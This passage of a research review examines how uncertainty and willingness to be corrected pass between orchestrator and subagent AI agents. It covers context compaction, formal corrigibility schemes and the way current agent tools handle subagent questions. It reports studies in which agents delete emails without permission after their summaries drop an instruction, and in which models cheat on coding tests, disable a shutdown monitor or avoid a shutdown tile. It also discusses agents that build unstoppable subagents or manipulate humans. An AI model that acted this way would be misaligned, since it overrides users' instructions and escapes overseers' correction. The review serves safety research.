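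The researchers tested the explanation directly by telling subagents to report pages they couldn't open while looking up economic growth figures, and the results were mixed. GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 73% to 64%. Telling a subagent to report its difficulties is therefore not enough if the orchestrator doesn't use the reports well. All four models in the study are old, and newer ones may do better.

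### Summaries an agent writes for itself

An agent can lose instructions even without delegating work. When its context window is nearly full, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called context compaction, is in effect a hand-off from the agent to itself, and any instructions missing from the summary are lost.

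*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether summaries written during long programming tasks kept three rules: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses grew because later summaries couldn't recover what earlier ones had left out. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

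For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often barely changed task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation and were lost when it was compacted. Losing the rules was not why some agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Real users' constraints survived more often, with 81% of 269 remaining after the next summary in 44 coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that many constraints are needed only to continue it correctly.

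Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report a much lower average survival rate of 17%. They inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of other material, usually at the beginning, and mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries. The 17% is a useful warning about isolated remarks made early in a long session, but the 81% is a better guide to ordinary coding work.

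They also show that an agent can act without permission when a summary drops an instruction. The agent had to suggest emails for deletion under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even with the instruction in view.

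Instructions about which of several acceptable answers to prefer were among the best preserved, but even the best open model tested kept only 36% of them. In one comparison, calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 24.4% to 38.3%. It worked much better to have a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list to the summary. That preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints.

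A list protects instructions from deletion, but a model can also overlook an instruction that is still in a long context. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates the two problems by comparing agents whose policy is intact, compacted, absent or pinned. If agents break an intact policy as often as a compacted one, better summaries won't help.

### Following a stated doubt

All these experiments track definite facts and instructions. No published study appears to have tested how an orchestrator's stated doubt about what its user wants affects a subagent's behaviour. The closest work concerns doubts about facts and earlier decisions.

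In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave agents a remark about an employee called Alice and asked them to approve or deny her access requests. Alice was not an administrator, so every approval in the table was a mistake.

| What the agent read | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
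| Rumor has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The wording clearly affected what the agents did, and two of the models treated "probably" as stronger than a rumour. But an agent can only take doubt into account if the text it reads still expresses it. Kwon also tested two products that store facts from conversations for later use. When a session mentioned Alice's promotion but not its later reversal, both products recorded the promotion as a plain fact. An agent that relied on these records wrongly approved 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other, although there were only 16 requests for each.

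Adding the doubt back as a label did not work reliably. Marking the record as unverified reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong approvals from 77% to 18% in another version of the task, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. A firm instruction to distrust the record stopped the wrong approvals, but also made every model refer every decision to someone else, even when the record was correct. The doubt was most useful when the agent could resolve it. Three models that were given a staff directory to check the record against all decided correctly.

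*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies doubts that arise inside a chain of agents. An agent that narrowly prefers one option may send the same instruction as an agent that is sure of it, so the recipient treats both as reliable. When Shi and colleagues attached a signal of the first agent's uncertainty, the recipient was less overconfident in every model they tested. They argue that a single confidence score doesn't give enough information about why an agent is unsure, and propose passing on part of its internal state. That would be hard with commercial models, whose internals users can't access.

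The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes existing systems in which agents debate and state their confidence and remaining uncertainties in words, so that others can decide how much weight to give them. But these agents are working out an answer together, whereas a subagent usually carries out a task that someone else has already interpreted.

### What this suggests about preferences

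Uncertainty about preferences is probably harder to pass on than the rules and field names in these experiments. A summary of "probably tea, possibly coffee" can mention both drinks without conveying how likely each one is. A subagent can also make tea without knowing that coffee was a possibility, and if Salle and colleagues are right about how models write summaries, models tend to drop information that is not needed to continue the task. In the book experiment, the orchestrators did replace an ambiguity with a guess.

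There are also reasons to expect less loss. The strongest models in the AppSci-Bench audit never lost the field they needed, and the highest rates in Sun and colleagues' experiment came from hand-offs under deliberate pressure. An orchestrator may also mention a doubt because it expects the subagent to find the answer. So neither 97.2% nor 9.9% is an estimate of how often doubts about preferences disappear. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that designers shouldn't assume a doubt has reached the subagent just because the orchestrator had it.

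A doubt is more likely to survive a handoff if part of it is written as an explicit condition. Li and colleagues argue that only constraints that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need a precise form, in response to the objection that many intentions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague to write this way. The drink-making robot's doubt fits Sun and colleagues' four fields: what not to do (use the last of the milk), until when (the robot knows which drink the person wants), who can settle it (only that person), and what to do in the meantime (fill the kettle). This protects the irreversible step, but it omits the 60% and 40% probabilities, so the lower level has no basis for choosing a drink if nobody answers.

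An experiment could test whether a hand-off preserves the orchestrator's probabilities. The orchestrator would receive evidence that the person is 60% likely to want tea in some runs and 95% likely in others, with coffee as the only alternative, and the researchers would record what it wrote in the hand-off. During the work, the subagent would see evidence five times as likely if the person wants coffee as if they want tea. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee should rise from 40% to 77% in the first case, but only from 5% to 21% in the second. If the drinks matter equally and switching is easy, the subagent should change to coffee only in the first case. Control hand-offs that stated the probabilities directly would help show whether a failure came from the message or from the subagent's reading of it.

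## Can willingness to be corrected be passed down instead of uncertainty?

A lower level that reliably stops on command may not need a belief about what the person wants. If the drink-making robot's brewing level has started making tea and the person says "stop", it can stop even if its instructions never listed coffee as a possibility. A stopping rule is also easier to include in a hand-off than a probability distribution. But the rule has to hold for every agent further down, including any that subagents create.

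*Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues that introduced the term, requires an agent to pass on its willingness to be corrected. Under its requirements, the agent should pursue its normal goal unless someone presses its shutdown button, in which case it should shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and it should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The requirement about other agents matters a lot in a hierarchical agent, because shutting down the upper level achieves little if its subagents keep working.

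### Why indifference stops at the first agent

One of the earliest proposals was utility indifference, which rewards the agent for shutdown by exactly enough to offset what it loses, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that before any press, the agent in effect plans as though nobody will ever tell it to shut down. It therefore doesn't prepare for shutdown, and it may build subagents that can't be stopped.

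Suppose an agent can build one of two subagents to do a job. An unstoppable subagent would earn 10, while a stoppable one would earn 9.9 because it has to keep checking for a stop signal. An agent with utility indifference would build the unstoppable one because it earns more.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, corrects this. The agent scores each plan in two imagined situations and adds the results:

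E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(stop)].

R_N is the normal reward and R_S is the reward for behaving properly after a stop command. The "do" means something outside the agent sets the human's instruction, so the agent gets no credit for influencing it. If R_S is −50 whenever anything keeps running after a stop command, the unstoppable subagent scores 10 − 50 = −40 and the stoppable one scores 9.9.

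Carey and Everitt compare four schemes in a model where "shutdown" means that the agent and all its subagents have stopped.

| Scheme | Does it discourage unstoppable subagents? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No | Doesn't prepare for a stop command |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if some obedient plan exists | Can still manipulate the human |
| Assistance game | Not shown; the result assumes the agent still controls shutdown | Can ignore instructions if its prior is wrong |
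| Constrained optimization | Yes, by direct requirement | Needs to know what harms the human |

Carey and Everitt's result for utility indifference requires that the agent's preferred first move always leave it able to obey afterwards, which rules out the unstoppable subagent by assumption. Their result for causal indifference requires only that one obedient plan exist. Both results also assume a vigilant human, one who asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. In one of their examples, both kinds of indifference lead the agent to manipulate the human into not asking.

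Carey and Everitt themselves propose constrained optimization, in which the agent maximizes its task reward using only plans under which it obeys, the human stays vigilant, and shutdown does no harm. But vigilance and harm both depend on the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent that knew this function could simply maximize it. Corrigibility was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary, so their definition is more useful as a target for other methods than as a method to implement now.

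### A second assembly line

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. At each step, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Without interference, they press it at the end of step 6. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining effort lobbying for an earlier or later press.

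Without a correction to its utility function, the agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button. Holtman's correction is a form of utility indifference. When people press the button, the agent receives the difference between the utility it would have gained without the press and the utility it can gain now, so it has no reason to lobby for or against the press.

At step 3, the agent can also build a second line that makes only petrol cars, with a subagent in charge. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other never stops. The two versions cost the same.

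| Main agent | Second line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes, for delay |
| Full correction | Indifferent between the two | No |
| Full correction and a penalty for bad prospects after a press | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | Yes, a little |

The uncorrected agent builds the stoppable line because an unstoppable one would lose it money on petrol cars after the press. Full correction removes both that concern and the motive to lobby. The penalty restores the concern about losses by taking away 10,000 whenever an agent starting work under the post-press rules would expect to earn less than 5. An unstoppable second line would lose 20 at every step, more than the 10 the main line could earn from electric cars, so the penalty would apply.

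Even with the penalty, the main agent sends the stop signal only after the press. The signal takes a step to arrive, and the second line builds ten more petrol cars during that step. Although the uncorrected agent lobbies, it sends the signal in time.

Now suppose the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The reward after the press counts only finished cars, so making engines doesn't reduce it. None of the four agents then has an incentive to make the engine subagent stoppable. This is a serious gap for hierarchical agents, whose subagents mostly work on parts of a job. A kitchen robot with a penalty for serving unwanted tea would have no reason to make the subagent that boils the water stoppable.

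Holtman considers penalizing every unstoppable subagent, but this requires precise definitions of "subagent" and "stopped". For example, the agent might subsidize a hobby club whose members build engines. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether the agent should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

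Agents may build subagents they can stop and redirect even if they aren't required to, because an agent that is unsure which subgoals it will pursue later can expect to do better with such subagents. Holtman expects this incentive to arise in most situations, and relies on it instead of proving that the corrected agent meets the requirement about subagents. The incentive is plausible, but it comes from uncertainty at the upper level, which corrigibility was supposed to replace. It also favours subagents that obey the agent that built them, and that agent may not pass on what the person says.

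### Penalizing the creation of incorrigible agents

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the agent's reward so that accepting an update to its goal, or a shutdown, is always the better choice. The agent first gets the ability to refuse updates at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing them in some other way. The new reward for each action is the value the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them:

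R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ · [i = accept].

Q is the expected return under the original goal, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no incentive to keep its goal for later.

Suppose an agent can either go straight to a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to disable the request. The values below are invented, with δ = 1.

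| Action | Original value | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Disable the request first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the request first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

An agent with the original goal does best by refusing shutdown, while an agent with the transformed goal does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown on the way, as the designer wants.

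The recursive version covers agents that create others. The agent can now also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so the original goal no longer gives it a reason to prefer subagents that resist updates. A penalty δ_P then applies to any action that creates an agent that isn't "recursively corrigible". A recursively corrigible agent has a goal that is corrigible itself and leads it to create only agents of the same kind. Combining Hudson's two definitions gives

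R = Q(s, a, refuse) − δ_P · [a creates an agent that isn't recursively corrigible] + δ · [i = accept].

The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q. If Q ranges from 0 to 10 and the penalty is 11, even the most useful forbidden subagent scores −1 before the bonus, which is worse than any permitted action.

Hudson proves that this produces a recursively corrigible goal from any original goal that doesn't value its own preservation. Until the first update request, the agent also does as well as one pursuing the original goal with the penalty included. If stoppable subagents take more resources to build than unstoppable ones, this comparison doesn't count that loss, because the penalized goal already requires stoppable subagents. The proof also assumes that an action has the same effects regardless of the agent's goal.

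The most demanding assumption is that the designer knows which actions create agents that aren't recursively corrigible. Hudson suggests that, for now, this list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But orchestrators usually create a subagent by writing a prompt for an existing model, which such a list would miss. Extending the list to prompts would be hard, since in Sun and colleagues' experiments an ordinary hand-off could turn a required approval into one that could wait.

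Hudson's experiments test only the basic version, without subagents. In one, an agent crossed a grid where a designated tile triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, compared with at most 9% for four other methods. One of those methods made refusal impossible, and its agents disabled the tile beforehand in 63% of runs. In a second grid, where the update changed which fruit the agent picked, offering a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

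Hudson also tried the idea as a prompt for three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The result is encouraging for a change that requires no training, but it doesn't show whether these models would pass the transformed goal on to a subagent.

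### An error bound for agents that create others

Real agents learn their goals imperfectly, so a guarantee for a perfect agent may not apply to them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to bound the effect of such errors. The agent has five separate scores that reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the other scores.

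The agent acts over T rounds, and one of its possible actions is to create another agent. A failure means acting without approval, shutting itself off unasked, lying, or having an irreversible effect. Nayebi's bound is

P(any failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ⋯ + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

Here ε combines the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, γ is the discount factor, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights leave wider safety margins.

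With γ = 0.05, the sum after only five rounds is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000, or about 168,000. The last term is the largest because discounting makes a failure in the fifth round count for very little in the agent's total score. An agent can therefore come very close to the best possible total and still be likely to fail late in the task.

The theorem's conditions require a discount factor γ below 0.1. Its three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest score possible in a round. Nayebi notes that when γ is below 0.5, a designer can meet this condition for the first margin by raising the weight on waiting for approval. But raising that weight also raises M, and it doesn't help the other two margins. The third margin is at most the fourth weight, while M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so 9γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards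 to allow higher discount factors, but doesn't derive the bound for that case. As it stands, the theorem is of little use for a subagent that takes 100 steps.

The bound also doesn't show that an agent would choose to create corrigible subagents. Nayebi assumes that every new agent inherits the five scores exactly, and counts only the first agent's failures. If an orchestrator and nine subagents each had at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 10%.

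This agent is also hard to use in practice because it waits for approval before every action. A subagent with 100 steps would need approval 100 times, and the robot controller that acts every 0.03 seconds couldn't work this way. The design might suit an agent that takes a few consequential actions, but most lower levels take many minor ones.

Nayebi considers what happens if an attacker changes an agent so that its descendants don't inherit the scores. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. But Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, which might be enough for a subagent with a short task.

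### When two agents must both ask

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two agents that act at the same time. Each can take action A, take action B, or ask the human to choose for it. The pair counts as corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both to ask. (In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its own choice.)

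In one example, the agents always receive the same payoff but don't know which of two versions of the game they are playing.

| First agent's action, second agent's action | Payoff in version 1 | Payoff in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 4 | 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 4 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 |

Suppose both versions are equally likely. If neither agent asks, their best option is to take A together, for a payoff of 3. If both ask, they get 4 when the human chooses well and 1 when the human chooses badly. Each agent should therefore ask, whatever the other does, if the human chooses well more than two thirds of the time. If the agents are 90% sure of version 1, the human has to choose well about 95% of the time before both will ask. If they are certain, asking can't improve the result.

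In this model, willingness to be corrected depends on uncertainty. If the upper level told both agents "this is version 1", they would have no reason to ask, even if the upper level was only 60% sure.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a single agent defending a computer network against an attacker, and its reasons for asking are much the same as in the off-switch game. With two agents whose interests might conflict, the pattern is less intuitive, and for some beliefs an agent asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. A designer therefore can't assume that two agents that each defer when alone will also defer when working together.

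These agents are peers, and neither instructs the other. In a real hierarchy, the upper level also influences what the lower level believes, so those beliefs wouldn't be fixed in advance as they are here.

### Do corrigible subagents come naturally?

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online essay, argues that designers should treat subagents as a separate problem. On this view, the hard part of corrigibility is getting an agent not to resist changes to its goal, because that is difficult to express as a ranking of final outcomes. Creating an incorrigible AI would be disastrous for the same reason as launching a nuclear war or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, which is that people couldn't undo it. An agent with a general preference for small, reversible effects would therefore avoid creating incorrigible subagents without a special rule.

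If this is right, the failure of utility indifference with subagents is a less serious objection to it. Wentworth and Lorell similarly hope that an agent pursuing subgoals will respect the necessary limits without a separate rule for each one. But the essay acknowledges that nobody has a ready method for giving an agent such a preference, and that utility indifference has other problems, including an incentive to manipulate information.

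The argument is strongest for the kind of subagent the essay has in mind, a powerful AI that could take over. An ordinary subagent that ignores "stop" may do much less damage than the AIs in the essay's examples, and a general measure of impact would be less likely to detect it. Holtman's engine line would make a few hundred unwanted engines, and a preference for small effects might tolerate that if the line was useful enough.

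The commenters mostly dispute other parts of the essay, but some of their points apply to subagents. One asked how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the world in 100 years, whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. It would be just as hard to tell whether a subagent had ignored a command if doing so left no lasting trace. The essay's author replied that people could prevent manipulation in the short term with tools that make AI systems choose low-impact, reversible actions, but that these tools don't exist yet.

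Another commenter preferred an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions, since people could then use instructions to correct its faults. The author objected that an AI prioritizing earlier instructions can't be told to stop doing so. A subagent would face this conflict if it were told in its first prompt to finish the tea whatever happened and in a later message to stop. This seems a more immediate concern for language-model subagents than deliberate resistance, because somebody has to decide in advance which message takes priority.

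### Obedient but wrong

Even a perfectly obedient subagent can pursue the wrong subgoal until someone notices. In the earlier drink example, the robot was 60% sure the person wanted tea. Its expected value was 6 if nothing could interrupt it and 9.4 if it could respond to evidence after step 3, when switching to coffee was worth 8.5.

Now give the brewing level no belief, but have it obey any command to stop making tea and make coffee. If the person wants coffee, let n be the probability that they notice the mistake and give this command at the end of step 3. The expected value is

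6 + 0.4 × n × 8.5 = 6 + 3.4n.

Obedience is worth 9.4, the same as holding a belief, when someone is watching closely (n = 1). It is worth 7.7 if the person notices half the time (n = 0.5) and 6 if they are in another room (n = 0). If step 2 uses the last of the milk, the command arrives too late, so obedience is worth 6 for any n.

The upper level could also do the watching. If it holds the 60–40 belief and sees the person take out a coffee filter, it can tell the brewing level to change course. The lower level then doesn't need a belief of its own, but the upper level has to see the relevant evidence and keep its belief up to date. If only the brewing level sees the filter, it has to report this to the upper level, and a subagent that doesn't know coffee was a possibility has little reason to do so.

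Hudson's coding experiment shows how separate the two problems are. The transformed goal nearly eliminated attempts to disable the monitor, but the models still tried to cheat in 92% of runs. The monitor caught almost all of these attempts. Without the monitor, the models' willingness to be shut down would not have changed the code they produced.

In an even simpler example from Nayebi, an action is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves every request. A fully corrigible agent asks for approval, receives it and takes the action, which leaves the human worse off than shutting down would have.

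Stopping can also do harm, which is why Carey and Everitt require that shutdown be safe at any time. They mention an AI system that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off immediately. On a smaller scale, a subagent that stops halfway through moving a set of files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

A command to stop also leaves open what the robot should do next. If the person says only "stop" while the robot is brewing tea, they may want coffee, weaker tea or nothing at all. An upper level that still has the 60–40 belief can guess coffee or ask a useful question, but a brewing level that has just the instruction to make tea can only stop and wait.

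## Which level is allowed to ask in today's agent systems?

A brewing level that is uncertain which drink the person wants could ask, provided its designers gave it a way to. In language-model systems, whether an agent can ask depends on the tools the software gives it and on the developer's rules for the model.

### Claude Code

An ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts with its own system prompt (standing instructions from whoever defined it), basic details such as the working directory, and a task prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude writes the task prompt even when the user picks the subagent by name. A preference the user mentions in conversation normally reaches the subagent only if Claude repeats it.

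Claude can ask the user multiple-choice questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. Claude Code removes this tool from subagents, even if a subagent's definition lists it. The exception is a fork, a subagent that continues from the current conversation and gets the same tools as its parent.

Other subagents can still trigger a request for permission, but "May I delete this file?" is not a question about which files the user wanted to keep. The user's answer can reveal a preference, because Anthropic lets users include a reason or a better idea when they refuse, and Claude can change its approach in response. If the brewing level needed permission to use the last of the milk, the person could refuse and say they wanted coffee. However, whether a request appears depends on the type of action and the user's settings, not on how unsure the agent is. A user who accepts file edits automatically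 may get no warning before a subagent edits the wrong file.

Without a permission request, a subagent in doubt has to guess or mention the doubt in its result. Claude could then ask the user and send the subagent the answer in a follow-up message. This may be slow, since the subagent might finish the job on a wrong assumption first. A designer can shorten the wait by limiting the subagent's turns. When the subagent reaches the limit, Claude receives its partial output and can tell it to continue.

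This arrangement keeps any uncertainty about the user's wishes with the main agent, unless Claude writes it into the task prompt. It also limits interruptions. Each call pauses work until the user answers, which may take a long time, but it can contain up to four questions, so Claude can combine questions about several subagents' tasks.

Anthropic notes that questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude studies the code before proposing changes. The read-only Plan subagent does research in this mode, and any doubt it reports can reach the user before an agent edits anything. This seems a good time to ask, because Trinh and colleagues found that agents discover many gaps only after exploring.

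### Asking the parent

Vercel's *Why Delegate*, a lesson on building coding agents, recommends a similar division. The parent plans the work, makes the decisions and is the only agent that asks the user questions. An "explorer" can read and search files but not change them. An "executor" can write files and run commands, but it follows precise instructions and can't ask the user anything.

Vercel recommends delegating work that has a clean hand-off, such as reading thirty files and returning a one-paragraph summary. Choosing between three software designs doesn't qualify, because the task is to make the decision itself. Tasks with ambiguous requirements also stay with the parent agent.

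This works for ambiguities the parent can see. But if the executor discovers one halfway through, it can't ask what the user wants, even though it has the tools to do something irreversible. Sending an explorer first reduces this risk if it reports what is unclear as well as what it found. The user gets few interruptions, but each extra delegation adds delay and uses more tokens because the new model run starts from scratch. Vercel therefore advises against delegating a job that the parent could do in three steps.

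Other software lets the lower level ask. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions* describes a library for the Pydantic AI framework that lets a designer give a subagent a tool called ask_parent. In its example, a subagent has to analyse revenue but doesn't know which period to use. It asks whether to use the first quarter, the second quarter or the full year, and waits. The parent chooses the full year, and the subagent continues.

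The parent in this example answers without consulting the user. That is fine if the user has already told it the period, because the parent is then supplying a detail it left out of the hand-off. If the parent doesn't have that information either, its answer is only a guess, though the subagent may treat it as settled.

In the drink example, the right drink is worth 10, a wasted step subtracts 0.5 and a question to the person subtracts 1. Suppose the brewing level spends one step asking its parent.

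| What the parent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Already knows the answer and passes it on | 9.5 |
| Asks the person and passes on the answer | 8.5 |
| Guesses tea from its 60–40 belief | 5.7 |

Making tea without asking or being interrupted is worth 6, so asking and getting only a guess in reply is worse than not asking. The parent should forward the question or at least reply that tea is only 60% likely, so that the brewing level can watch for further evidence.

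Vstorm suggests a limit of one or two questions for simple tasks and up to ten for exploratory ones. After that, the subagent uses its best judgment or returns partial results. Designers can also tell the subagent to proceed on the most reasonable assumption if an answer takes too long, and to record that assumption in its output. This is better than guessing silently, but it doesn't undo an irreversible action, such as using the last of the milk.

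Delays depend on how the parent runs the subagent. In synchronous mode, the task can't continue until the parent answers. In asynchronous mode, the parent can do other work, but it sees the question only when it checks on the task, and the subagent waits until then. Nine subagents limited to three questions each could ask 27 in total. Forwarding them all would be a nuisance, so the parent would do better to answer those it can and combine the rest.

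### Returning a subgoal that needs rethinking

In *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a robot's subagent must return control to the main agent if it can't make progress without changing its subgoal or constraints. The main agent gives the subagent the subgoal in words, along with the constraints and relevant context. The subagent, which runs the same model with a separate context, looks at camera images and chooses where and how the robot should grasp or place things. Conventional software then plans and executes the movements.

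The subagent handles problems that don't affect the subgoal. In one run, it found that a planned grasp on a butter box was 27 mm off and moved the gripper 20 mm before closing it. If the subgoal seems wrong, the subagent returns the evidence to the main agent. Its report includes the outcome and the reason for it, the subagent's choices, any unresolved issues, and a current image.

The main agent's history H then grows according to

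Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ)),

where gᵢ is the subgoal, hᵢ is everything that happened while the subagent worked on it, ρ(hᵢ) is the report, and ⊕ means adding to the end. The main agent doesn't see the rest of hᵢ, so a doubt that the subagent leaves out of its report is lost to later decisions.

Lee and colleagues tested the language-model agents with Gemini 3.8 Flash, running them three times on each of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. They ran Cosmos 3, a model that controls the robot directly, ten times on each task.

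| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| RobotUse | 45.0% |
| RobotUse as a single agent | 40.8% |
| CaP-X, which writes robot programs | 38.3% |
| Cosmos 3 | 42.3% |

The single agent had the same tools and instructions but kept everything in one conversation, and it used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. The hand-offs didn't noticeably hurt performance, and the difference in success, 54 runs against 49 out of 120, could easily be chance. On a real robot arm, RobotUse learned three simple tasks from a few attempts and then succeeded in all 75 test trials.

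These results don't show how much the duty to return contributed, because the researchers didn't test subagents without it. The tasks also had fixed goals and no person to ask. In this design, the main agent can reconsider a subgoal without interrupting anyone, but doing so takes another round of planning. Lee and colleagues report that the main agent took an average of 11 to 12 turns per task in two sets of simulated runs.

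One result does involve an unclear request. The robot had trouble with instructions such as putting an object "in front of the bowl", which could mean different places depending on where the speaker is. After reviewing its failures, the system added a rule to its written guidance that defined such phrases from the robot's point of view. This worked because the test accepted only one reading. Someone sitting across the table might mean the opposite side of the bowl, but a subagent following the rule would have no doubt to report.

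### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also write general rules for when a model should ask. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it gained rules for agents in September 2025 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). The latest version, from October 29, 2026, has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Cornelißen (2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), OpenAI doesn't consider its current models fully compliant.

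In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's intentions. Using the last of the milk is such an action, but filling the kettle isn't. If a request was unclear, the model was supposed to give an answer that worked under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask when appropriate. An agent also had to limit the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. For example, it could offer to archive old promotional emails that a user had asked it to delete.

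For longer tasks, the 2025 version required the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covered the subgoals the agent could pursue, the side effects that were acceptable, and when it had to pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking, the agent proposes non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then asks for corrections, so the user can check several guesses in a single message. OpenAI warned against a scope so narrow that users had to approve trivial actions, because they might start approving everything automatically.

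The agent needed explicit authorization to create subagents. It had to ensure that they, and any subagents they created, stayed within the same scope and obeyed later changes, including orders to stop. The main uncertainties were therefore supposed to be settled at the top, while the lower levels inherited limits and a duty to accept correction. OpenAI's suggested format for recording a scope also included a free-text field, where an orchestrator could note uncertainty about a preference, such as "probably tea, possibly coffee".

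Only the original user or developer could approve a wider scope. An orchestrator could presumably answer a subagent's question about the task, but it couldn't authorize the subagent to exceed the budget. If the subagent needed more money, the question had to go to the user or developer, and that part of the work had to wait.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found them similar overall. When a request is ambiguous, the model should still cover several readings if it can, as the robot does by bringing a tray with both drinks. It should also check with the user if it expects them to regret the request on reflection. A new note bars the model from delegating to get around restrictions, so an orchestrator can't have a subagent do something the orchestrator isn't allowed to do.

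The rule on controlling side effects moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice because users could already approve the side effects they wanted. A new section on oversight requires models to remain correctable, and Cornelißen adds that they should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

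Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Rules have a practical advantage when an agent delegates, because ordinary software can check whether a subagent has exceeded its budget but can't easily check whether it used good judgment. Good judgment matters more when a subagent is unsure about something nobody anticipated.

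Under the new version, a model that can predict a user's choice may also raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. This partly addresses the problem of fully updated deference, because the user keeps the decision even if the model is confident about what it will be. The principle is hard to apply after a hand-off. A subagent that receives only "make tea" can't tell whether the user asked for tea or the orchestrator predicted that they would. To follow the principle, it would need a hand-off that distinguishes the user's instructions from the orchestrator's guesses.
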